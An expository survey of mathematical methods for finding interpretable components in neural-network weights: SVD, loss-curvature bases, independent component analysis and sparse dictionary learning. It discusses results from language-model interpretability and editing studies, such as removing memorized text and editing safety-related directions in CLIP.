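A large singular value does not make a component important, because its effect also depends on how much of the real inputs lies along its read direction. The average squared size of component k's contribution to the output is

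σₖ² vₖᵀCvₖ, where C = E[xxᵀ]

The matrix C is the covariance of the inputs, computed without subtracting their mean. A component of strength 10 with typical readings of 0.01 contributes a tenth as much as a component of strength 1 with typical readings of 1.

An analyst can take this into account by looking for the low-rank matrix Ŵ that best reproduces the outputs, instead of the entries of W:

minimize E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^½‖²

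The plain SVD solves this problem when the inputs are spread equally in all directions. Otherwise, the best write directions uₖ are the principal components of the layer's outputs, again computed without subtracting the mean. Component k is then uₖ(uₖᵀW), and the read directions uₖᵀW need not be perpendicular to each other.

In the two-by-two example, the weighted decomposition returns both planted units exactly if their readings average zero and are uncorrelated, and unit 1's readings vary more. The outputs then have principal components (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the two readings vary equally and are even slightly correlated, the weighted decomposition mixes the units as thoroughly as the plain SVD did. It needs uncorrelated readings rather than perpendicular read directions, and it still needs perpendicular write directions.

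The answer also depends on which matrix the analyst decomposes. Manvi and Tajreen (*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, 2026) cut the weight matrices of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, into tiles of neighboring columns and ran a separate SVD on each tile. They measured how much of a layer's output on Wikipedia text lay along the resulting write directions. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the average tile direction carried about 12% of the output's squared length, compared with 1.5% for the average direction from the whole matrix.

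Those averages make the tiles look better than they are. With the default settings there are 36 directions of each kind. The directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%, and their average can't exceed 2.8%. They average 1.5%, so together they cover about half of the output. The shares of the tile directions add up to more than 400%, which is possible only because many of those directions overlap. The tiles also depend on the order of the MLP neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the network's behavior, but it would group different columns together and so produce different "mechanisms".

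### Readable directions

Singular vectors of trained language models' weight matrices often look meaningful. In 2022 two researchers took the SVD of the MLP matrices and the value-output products in GPT-2 models, then listed the vocabulary tokens that each singular vector promoted most. Many lists had an obvious theme, such as fire or newspapers, while random matrices produced no themes. The researchers also subtracted the "fire" component from one attention head near the end of the network. This lowered the log-probability of "fire" on a prompt that called for the word much more than subtracting other components of the same head did.

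Still, removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, since many layers seemed to do similar processing at the same time.

Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply the idea to the MLP layers of the GPT-2 family in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They treat each singular component as a detector that responds to a pattern in the input, joined to an effector that writes a meaning to the output. They then measure how much each subspace contributes directly to the model's predictions. This takes far less computing than training a sparse autoencoder, and it uses the model's own weights instead of an approximation. But every exact factorization of W is equally faithful to the weights, including the row and column splits of the two-by-two example, so this faithfulness can't show that the SVD chose the right units.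 Measuring how much each chosen component contributes can't show it either.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella address that question more directly in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). They trained a toy model whose features they could see, together with an attention head that had to respond to particular pairs of features. In one run, the model stored 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to respond to 20 pairs. After training, the head's singular vectors lined up with all 40 features in those pairs. These features had also become nearly perpendicular to the others during training, which reduced interference.

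Training had thus led the toy model to meet the SVD's conditions. The experiment's design also helped, because the target strengths of the 20 pairs ranged from 26 down to 7, which kept the singular values apart. Franco and colleagues then froze the features and made their directions more uneven, up to about the level they had estimated for GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. They count this as good alignment, but a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees, which is a large error if the goal is to delete the component.

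In real models nobody knows the features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head responds to a few features that match its singular vectors, a few singular components should account for its attention. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the heads that handle this task in Pythia-160M, a small language model, one to four components were typically enough. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, this sparsity disappeared.

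That is good evidence that the singular directions are better than arbitrary ones, but another basis, perhaps one whose directions aren't perpendicular, might do better still. The experiment also confirms the warning about size, since the largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values.

### Causal tests of singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used an optimizer to select the singular directions that matter in GPT-2 Small. They decomposed every attention head and MLP layer, gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. On the Mary-and-John task, the masks kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task where the model had to predict "he" or "she", they kept about 3%,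 and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%.

Some of the chosen directions were easy to interpret. In one head known to copy names, one direction responded to the first token of the text, another separated names from actions, and a third picked out names wherever they appeared. This is consistent with the idea that one head does several jobs, although these labels don't show that the jobs are separate in the weights.

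The pronoun task shows why a singular value is a poor guide to importance. One direction in the last layer had a singular value of 22.07, more than twice that of any other gender or number direction listed, and it promoted words such as "herself" and "her". Its mask was almost zero because its average reading was nearly the same on prompts about men (0.755) as on prompts about women (0.774). A direction with a singular value of 9.15 had average readings of −0.273 and 0.652 on the two sets of prompts, and its mask was 1.

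When a mask in these matrices was zero, the model received the component's reading from a similar prompt with a different answer. The first direction gives nearly the same reading on both kinds of prompt, so the swap changes almost nothing. Deleting the direction would remove a steady contribution of about 17 (22.07 times 0.76) toward feminine words on every prompt, so the swap's small effect doesn't show that it is safe to delete. A mask trained this way identifies the directions that distinguish between answers, but the model may still need the others.

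Ahmad and colleagues also directly replaced the readings of all the gender directions with the averages for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". They had to multiply the singular values by five to reverse all the answers of both kinds. So the directions causally affect the pronoun, but at normal strength they account for only part of the behavior. The masks could only scale fixed singular vectors, not rotate them, so the experiment could not have found a better basis if there was one.

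Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, tested actual deletion on CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. Their method, SITH, takes the SVD of each attention head's value-output matrix and describes each write direction as a combination of a few text concepts, without needing any images. It described one direction as shades of red and another as winter scenes.

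The first experiment aimed to stop CLIP from relying on backgrounds when it classified birds. The test images show birds in the wrong setting, such as land birds over water. Deleting the background directions raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. This is one of the better demonstrations that a label read from the weights can predict the effect of a deletion. However, much of the gain doesn't depend on the SVD, since an earlier method that deletes whole heads reached 68.0%.

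The second test was closer to removing an unwanted behavior. Gentile and colleagues deleted directions associated with nudity, violence and similar content so that the model would return a safe match even for an unsafe query. For unsafe text queries, the right safe image appeared among the top ten results 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% after it. For unsafe image queries, the figure rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. A version of CLIP trained specifically for this purpose scored 46.3% for text and 62.3% for images. The edit did almost no harm to safe queries, but this means little because it also barely changed the results for unsafe ones. Deleting directions with the right labels was not enough to remove the behavior, perhaps because SITH edits only attention heads and the MLP layers kept the same information.

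### A basis from loss curvature

Weighting by input covariance accounts for the inputs a component receives, but not for whether later layers use its output. A basis built from the curvature of the loss accounts for both. The loss measures the model's prediction errors, and its curvature along a direction in weight space measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in that direction. If the curvature is low, changing the weights along that direction raises the loss only slightly, at least on average.

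Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used such a basis to remove memorized text from language models. For each MLP matrix they collected two averages over about 20 million tokens of text:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

Here a is the input to the matrix, and g is the gradient at its output, which measures how much the loss would respond to small changes there. The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are common directions in the input, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G are output directions that affect the loss. Written in these directions, the matrix becomes

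W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Every read direction can feed every write direction, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has up to a million components instead of a thousand. The estimated curvature of component (i, j) is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues. Under the same approximation, deleting the component raises the average loss by about ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ. This combines the component's size in the weights, how common its input is and how much its output matters. Merullo and colleagues ranked components by λᵢμⱼ alone, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

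Deleting the low-curvature components targets memorization, even though earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature, because the curvature here is averaged over all the data. For any one memorized passage, the loss rises steeply in some direction, since a small change in the weights breaks the recitation. But different passages have different steep directions, so each of these is nearly flat on average, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

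The separation is far from complete. At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the bottom half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, and the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Even so, an edit to three layers stopped most of the recitation. The table compares this edit with deleting small singular values and with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts other text, so lower is better.

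| Edit to the 7B model | Memorized training passages still recited | Memorized quotations still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature basis | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Neither of the first two edits was trained on memorized examples, though the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit. Both worked far better than BalancedSubnet on famous quotations, which none of the methods had used.

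The plain SVD did about as well as the curvature basis on this model, so it is hard to argue that the curvature directions are the true units of memorization. The curvature basis had a clearer advantage in two other models. In the 1B version of the model, 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit. In an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels, both edits cut the memorized answers from 81.6% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature basis and only to 67.8% with the SVD.

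The curvature edit also damaged other abilities of the 7B model. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning tests and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on recalling facts from memory and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rare kinds. It fell by 78% on naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed on naming a country's largest city.

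Merullo and colleagues are not sure why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorized its sums, or it may calculate them precisely with directions that little other text uses. The consequence is the same for someone editing the weights, because low average curvature identifies directions that the sampled text rarely uses. A sample with more arithmetic would presumably have protected more of the arithmetic.

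The edit avoids one weakness of the SVD. Many of the lowest eigenvalues are close together, which makes the individual directions there unreliable, but this hardly matters because the edit deletes them as a block. However, the block contains recitation, arithmetic and rare facts, and the curvature ranking can't separate them.

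## Independent component analysis

Principal component analysis can't separate two directions along which the data vary equally, because it uses only variances and correlations. Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the shape of the distribution. It assumes that the data come from the model

x = As

Here s holds hidden sources that vary independently, and each column of the mixing matrix A is the direction in which one source moves the data. The usual example is a party where several microphones each record a different mixture of the same voices. The analyst sees only x and wants to recover both A and s. The columns of A don't have to be perpendicular, so ICA can in principle find units that the SVD can't.

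An ICA of a layer's inputs also gives a factorization of the weight matrix that receives them. If A is invertible, with columns aₖ, and rₖᵀ is row k of A⁻¹, then source k equals rₖᵀx, and

W = (Wa₁)r₁ᵀ + (Wa₂)r₂ᵀ + …

Component k has read direction rₖ and write direction Waₖ. The components sum to W for any invertible A, whether or not the sources are real.

### Whitening and rotation

The first step, whitening, gives the data a variance of one in every direction. After subtracting the mean, the analyst rotates the data onto their principal axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and rotates back. The scale of a source is arbitrary, so suppose that every source has variance one. The covariance of x is then C = AAᵀ, and the whitened data are

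z = C^(−½)x = Qs, where Q = C^(−½)A

Because QQᵀ = C^(−½)AAᵀC^(−½) = I, the matrix Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Only this rotation remains undetermined. In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) describe ICA as a rotation, a rescaling and a second rotation. PCA gives the first rotation, and the second must be found using independence.

Many algorithms use the central limit theorem to find the second rotation. A sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the algorithms search for the axes along which the data look least Gaussian. Varimax is closely related to this search. One measure of how far data are from Gaussian is excess kurtosis, defined as kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that if the sources s have variance one and w has length one,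 the excess kurtosis of wᵀs is the sum over k of wₖ⁴ times the excess kurtosis of source k.

A source that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has excess kurtosis −2. With two such sources, an axis at angle θ to the first has excess kurtosis

−2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The excess kurtosis is −2 at the true axes, −1.25 at 30 degrees and −1 at 45 degrees, so its absolute value is largest at the true axes. PCA cannot find these axes because the variance is one at every angle. If both sources are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, so searching for its largest absolute value cannot find them either.

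In the colored shapes example from the first section, if the four objects are equally common, the color contrast (blue or red) and the shape contrast (square or circle) are independent ±1 sources. ICA returns these two contrasts, not an arbitrary rotation of them, but like PCA it never returns "blue" by itself.

### The identifiability theorem

Pierre Comon gave the standard result in 1994. The distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns if A is invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian.

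The proof uses a theorem from the 1950s by Darmois and Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. If an analyst finds another set of independent components, each is a weighted sum of the true sources, and no non-Gaussian source can contribute to two of them. Since there are as many components as sources, each component must contain just one source. The result still holds if one source is Gaussian, because adding some of that source to another component would make the two components correlated.

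ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources, because of the same symmetry behind the objection to varimax. With variance one, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged. If the sources had different variances before whitening, PCA could have used the difference to separate them, but only if their columns in A were perpendicular.

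The theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, which is a weaker condition than nonzero excess kurtosis. Forré gives the example of a source that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, which has zero excess kurtosis. Such sources are identifiable, but a search based on kurtosis can't find them. Practical algorithms often use other measures.

### Samples and sources when the data are weights

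The theorem is about a distribution, and a trained weight matrix is a single object. Anyone applying ICA to it has to decide what varies from sample to sample.

One option is to run the network on many inputs and treat each activation vector as a sample. This provides plenty of data, but the resulting factorization depends on the inputs. In the two-by-two example, W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. If the input coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA gives the column split. If the planted readings, x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, are independent and non-Gaussian, it gives the row split. Both conditions can't hold at once, because independent coordinates would make the readings correlated through x₁. A different dataset could therefore switch the result from one split to the other without any change to the weights.

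Another option is to treat each row of W as a sample. The read directions are then the mixing directions, and the entries of each write direction are the values of one source. Independent sources are uncorrelated, so the write directions must be nearly perpendicular once the analyst has subtracted the average row. This is half of the SVD's restriction, which requires both the write directions and the read directions to be perpendicular. Treating columns as samples would restrict the read directions instead, so the analyst must choose a side, as with varimax.

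Rows are also scarce. The first MLP matrix in a layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 rows of 768 numbers, and after whitening, the analyst must use them to estimate a rotation with 294,528 angles. The analyst can't collect more rows, and the existing ones are unlikely to be independent draws, since training adjusts all the neurons together to reduce a shared error.

An embedding matrix, which has one row for each word, is a more natural case for ICA. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings and tested whether the components were independent. If two components sᵢ and sⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average of sᵢ²sⱼ² is 1. A component about dishes and one about scholars and statesmen scored 0.99, but dishes and beer scored 1.93, and DNA and acids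 scored 2.32. The components were all uncorrelated and easy to label, but some pairs were clearly not independent.

ICA can work on a weight update when the analyst knows how the update arose. In a fully connected layer, each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs in the training batch. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used this to recover private training images, treating the images as the sources and the pixel positions as the samples. With the added assumption that images are smooth, ICA could recover them from batches of up to 1,024.

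After one step of plain gradient descent, the weight difference is a multiple of that gradient, so the same attack would apply. After thousands of steps, the difference combines far more inputs than the matrix has dimensions. Each source is also a single training example, while a behavior may come from many of them.

The analyst can also collect many fine-tuned versions of one model and treat each version's weight difference from the original as a sample. A source is then the strength of some weight change across the models, and its column in A, reshaped into a matrix, may have rank greater than one. An analyst who trains the models can make the sources roughly independent by choosing at random which behaviors each model learns. In a public collection, the behaviors will be correlated because people tend to train certain behaviors together. Even a few hundred models are a small sample when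 each has millions of weights.

*Adapters as Data* (2026) describes research that treats collections of weights as data. Many of these collections consist of LoRA adapters, which store a low-rank weight change as a product of two thin matrices. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out that different pairs of matrices can give the same product, so a method that takes the stored matrices as data may respond to differences that have no effect on the model. They convert each update to a standard form with a QR decomposition followed by an SVD, and could predict an adapter's attributes and performance from that form. The standard form makes adapters comparable, but the singular components within each one can still be mixtures.

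### Dependent sources

If the sources are dependent, ICA can return a clear but wrong answer. Suppose blue and red objects are equally common, but nine in ten blue objects are squares and nine in ten red objects are circles. The color contrast still has an excess kurtosis of −2. The direction that separates blue circles from red squares is zero on the other 90% of objects, so its excess kurtosis is 7. A search for the largest excess kurtosis picks that direction first. The perpendicular direction in the whitened data then separates blue squares from red circles. Although the data have changed, the network may still read color and shape through separate components, as before.

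Independent subspace analysis allows dependence within groups of sources and requires independence only between groups. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, introduced irreducible groups, which don't split into smaller independent parts. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the division into such groups is unique. *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* explains that the order of the groups and any invertible mixing within each group remain undetermined.

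Each group is therefore a block, like a set of components with nearly equal singular values. For example, if the paired values of two sources always lie on a circle, with every angle equally likely, the sources are uncorrelated but dependent, and no pair of axes is better than another.

*Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* shows that in some cases an analyst can run ordinary ICA and then sort the components into groups. In language, the groups may not have clear boundaries. For example, the DNA component in Oyama and colleagues' data depended on acids (2.32), blood and organs (1.95), and evolution (1.81), each of which is presumably linked to other components too. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides network activations into subspaces that are less dependent on each other, but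 acknowledges that its division isn't fine enough.

### Superposition, noise and small samples

Superposition is less of an obstacle for ICA than for the SVD, at least in theory. If five independent, non-Gaussian features lie along different directions in a plane, a theorem in Forré's notes implies that unlimited data would determine all five directions. However, each data point has only two coordinates, which can't determine the amounts of all five features. Knowing the five write directions, the columns of U, also doesn't determine the components of W. Because U has more columns than rows, W = UVᵀ has many solutions for V, so an editor would know where each component writes but not what it reads. Standard ICA algorithms also return at most as many components as there are dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning, the subject of the next section, adds an assumption that can determine the amounts.

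Noise causes a different problem. If x = As + ε and the noise ε has covariance Σ, then C = AAᵀ + Σ, and whitening no longer leaves a pure rotation. Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable under Gaussian noise with any covariance if the columns of A are linearly independent and every source is "Gaussian-free", meaning that it can't be written as the sum of another variable and independent Gaussian noise. Without that second condition, the Gaussian part of a source could equally be counted as part of ε.

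With few samples, high kurtosis is weak evidence of a source, because pure noise can produce it too. In 1,000 whitened samples of Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, a typical sample has a squared length of about 768. Along this sample's direction, its squared projection is also about 768, while the squared projections of all 1,000 samples add up to only 1,000. The excess kurtosis in that direction is therefore at least 768²/1,000 − 3, or about 587. With a million samples, one sample of that length would contribute only about 0.6 to the kurtosis.

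ICA returns as many components as the analyst asks for, up to the dimension of the data. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) notes that if there are fewer real sources than components, some components will contain only noise. The results also differ slightly from run to run.

### Nonlinear mixtures

A linear model suits a single weight matrix, but it is less suited to tracing activations deep inside a network back to sources in the world, because many nonlinear steps lie between the two. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence alone isn't enough to identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture.

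*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to construct false solutions. One is to replace x₁ with its percentile, then replace x₂ with its percentile among cases that have the same x₁, and so on. The results are always independent, even if the original sources were not. The other is to transform each true source into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians and then reverse the transformation. This mixes the sources but leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

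Hyvärinen, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues later found that observing another variable, such as the time or a class label, can restore identifiability. In their models, the sources are independent given each value of that variable, and their distributions change enough from one value to another. The variable helps in a similar way to the second matrix W′ in the three-way example, which was useful because the strengths of the two units changed by different amounts. For sources that come in dependent groups, *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) proves that the groups are identifiable, but not the individual sources inside them.

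Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed, restricts the mixing function f instead. At every point, the directions in which the different sources move the data must be perpendicular:

log |det J| = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖

J is the matrix whose columns are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂sᵢ. Gresele and colleagues prove that this condition excludes the percentile solutions whenever the observed variables are dependent. For mixtures that preserve angles, it also excludes almost all rotated-Gaussian solutions. These results rule out large classes of false solutions but don't prove that the remaining solution is unique. For a linear mixture, the condition requires the columns of A to be perpendicular, which superposition makes impossible.

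A related approach changes the model so that its features are nearly perpendicular. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap between its dictionary entries, then fine-tuned the model around it. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a word problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624. This training may make a model easier to edit, but it isn't evidence about the units of the original model, since the entries overlapped more without the penalty.

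### ICA on language models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million residual-stream activations per layer. With raw activations and a strict stopping rule, the algorithm converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length one raised this to 8. Accepting layers where 95% of the components had converged raised it to 10.

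Convergence isn't a sign that the components are right. With only 1,000 samples, a size at which pure noise can produce enormous kurtosis, the strict rule accepted 9 layers. Dividing each vector by its length also departs from the model x = As, because a large value of one source then shrinks every source's reading, which makes even independent sources dependent.

The components were still useful. Liu and Han measured how well a classifier could recognize topics and other concepts from a few selected components. ICA did about as well as public sparse autoencoders, which have much larger dictionaries, and consistently better than PCA. This is good evidence that the shape of the distribution contains information that variance doesn't capture. They also deleted the components most closely linked to one topic and measured the effect on classifiers for that topic and for others. ICA was more selective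 than the autoencoders when they deleted few components, but the autoencoders caught up as more were deleted.

Liu and Han sampled 50 components from each model for human annotators to label. The annotators could label 142 of the 150, and had high confidence in 127 of those labels. A second expert then wrote prompts that should or shouldn't activate each of the 127 components. The results fully supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other 6. One GPT-2 component responded to the word "after". Its score was −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" but only 1.5 when "through" replaced it.

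These tests show that the labels predict when a component is active, not that the components are independent or that the network uses them separately. High kurtosis doesn't show this either, because ICA maximizes it by design. The autoencoders' directions also had higher kurtosis than random directions, which is stronger evidence because the autoencoders weren't trained to maximize kurtosis.

High kurtosis may simply indicate a narrow pattern. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less of the preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The "after" component had an excess kurtosis of 298, while one that detected repeated section headings had 23. Liu and Han suggest that this narrowness makes high-kurtosis components easier to label, since a few examples are enough to reveal a recurring word or short phrase.

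ICA and sparse autoencoders also find different directions. The autoencoder entry closest to ICA's "after" component had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with it, which is an angle of 64 degrees. But that entry was the autoencoder's most active one on the example that most strongly activated the ICA component. Someone who wanted to delete the model's response to "after" would have two plausible but quite different directions to choose from.

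## Sparse dictionary learning

With enough data, independence can determine the directions of five features in a plane, but not how much of each feature a particular activation vector contains. Sparse dictionary learning makes a different assumption, that only a few features are active on any one input. Its model is

x = Dz

Here x is an activation vector with d coordinates. The dictionary D has N unit-length columns, which are the features' directions, and N can be larger than d. The code z gives the amount of each feature, and at most m of its entries are nonzero. The features don't have to be independent, but they must occur in enough different combinations.

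An analyst may be unable to work out z from x even if they know D, and must work out D as well if they have only activation vectors. A unique answer to one of these problems does not guarantee a unique answer to the other.

### Finding the code when the dictionary is known

With the five evenly spaced directions in a plane, if only one feature is active, x points along that feature's direction and the code is obvious. If two features can be active, any of the ten pairs of directions can produce the same x. Even if the amounts can't be negative, three of those pairs can still produce it.

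*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the general condition. The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, which is 3 for the five directions in a plane. If a code has fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries, every other code for the same signal has more. To see why, suppose that z and z′ both have at most m nonzero entries and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. If 2m is less than spark(D), any 2m columns of D are linearly independent, so z = z′.

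The spark can't exceed d + 1, and a dictionary with random entries reaches that maximum with probability one. In 768 dimensions, such a dictionary therefore determines every code with up to 384 active features. But finding the spark of a particular dictionary means searching through combinations of its columns, which is impractical for a large one.

Coherence is much easier to calculate. It is the largest absolute cosine μ between two different columns. If (p − 1)μ < 1, any p columns are linearly independent, because the column with the largest coefficient overlaps too little with the others for them to cancel it. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the code is unique if

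m < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This bound covers very few active features when the dictionary is large. The coherence of N unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). For 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions this is about 0.035, so the bound covers at most 14 active features, even with the best arrangement of vectors. For 10,000 random vectors in the same space, the coherence is about 0.2 and the bound covers only two or three.

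### Why typical data are easier

The coherence bound has to hold for the worst possible set of active features, in which every overlap is as large as μ and their effects all add up. In typical data, most overlaps are much smaller and their effects partly cancel.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.036. Suppose ten of 10,000 such features are active, with strength 1 and random signs, and an analyst projects x onto every dictionary direction. The projection for an inactive feature then has a typical size of about 0.036 × √10, or 0.11. The largest inactive projection is about 0.44 in size, while the active ones are mostly above 0.8, so the analyst can tell them apart. Ten active features is already several times more than the bound covers for this dictionary.

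With 40 active features, the largest inactive readings reach about 0.9 and some active ones fall to about 0.5. Reading along each direction is no longer enough, but a method that searches for a combination can still succeed. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. As Bruckstein and colleagues explain, though, minimizing the sum of the absolute amounts gives the same answer if the columns overlap little and the code is sparse enough. For random dictionaries, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, quote the condition

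d ≥ Cm log(N/m)

where C is a constant. The number of dimensions must exceed the number of active features, but only by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dictionary.

This success depends on which features occur together. If a language model often combines features with similar directions, its codes can be ambiguous, even though codes for the same number of randomly chosen features would not be.

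### Finding the dictionary from the data

An input's support is the set of features active on it. Inputs with support {1, 2} span the plane containing d₁ and d₂, and inputs with support {1, 3} span the plane containing d₁ and d₃. If the three directions are linearly independent, the planes meet only along d₁, so we can recover that direction from the data.

Hillar and Sommer turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that no two different codes with at most m active features give the same x. If the data contain m + 1 random examples of every possible support, then with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly, using at most m active features per input, has the same columns up to order and scale.

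The number of examples the theorem requires is (m + 1) times the number of ways to choose m features from N. For 10,000 features, this is about 150 million examples if two are active at once, and about 10⁴⁶ if 14 are. A second version requires even more examples, but its codes work for every dictionary that meets the assumption. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and computer experiments suggest that much less data is enough.

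*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that a dictionary can be recovered without data showing every combination of features, which real text will never provide. The proof requires that each feature be the only one common to all the supports (sets of features active together) that contain it, and that all features appear in the same number of supports. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid and each row and column is a support, each feature is the only one shared by its row and column. These 20 supports are enough, out of about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. The proof still requires a very large number of examples per support, though in small simulations a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough.

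The colored shapes from the first section meet this condition, since blue is the only feature common to blue squares and blue circles. Earlier, an analyst looking for the sparsest account chose "blue square" and three other compound features, because each object always had the same amounts of color and shape. If the amounts vary, a single "blue square" direction can't rebuild every blue square. Seven examples of each object, no two with the same ratio of color to shape, are then enough to determine blue, red, square and circle, by Garfinkle and Hillar's count.

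The result also holds with noise. If every input is within ε of its reconstruction, and ε is small enough, the error in each recovered direction is at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the dictionary and the examples. It is very large if the ratio of color to shape barely varies, and a little noise can then make the compound features fit the data as well as the true ones. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate the constant in general.

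An analyst also has to guess N. In the grid example, each extra column in the learned dictionary can reduce the number of guaranteed features by one, so a dictionary of 110 must contain at least 90 of the 100 true directions. But if two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate them. The data determine at most the plane they span, so an editor would have to treat that plane as a block.

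Garfinkle and Hillar also give an example in which the dictionary is unique but the codes are not. The dictionary has five perpendicular directions, d₁ to d₅, and a sixth along d₁ + d₃ + d₅. The features are arranged in a ring, and only neighbors are active together. The data determine all six directions, but some inputs that combine features 5 and 6 equal d₁ + d₃, so they have a second two-entry code that uses features 1 and 3.

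### What sparse autoencoders do differently

These theorems are about exact solutions, and most researchers who study language models use sparse autoencoders, which take a shortcut. A typical one calculates

z = σ(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E is the encoder, b is an offset, and σ sets most entries of the code to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts E, D and b to bring x̂ close to x. Such an encoder is called amortized because it computes every code with one learned formula instead of searching for each input's code separately. This makes training on billions of activations practical, but the formula may miss the best code even when the dictionary is right.

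Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured this loss in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts, matched their dictionary entries, and calculated the overlap between their codes as the number of entries active in both divided by the number active in either. When the encoder could use both positive and negative amounts, the matched entries had an average cosine of 0.935, but the codes had an overlap of only 0.487. Replacing the encoder with a search algorithm, with the same dictionaries, raised the overlap to 0.914. An encoder that refined its answer over five steps, with a penalty on dictionaries whose entries are hard to tell apart, reached an overlap of 0.997.

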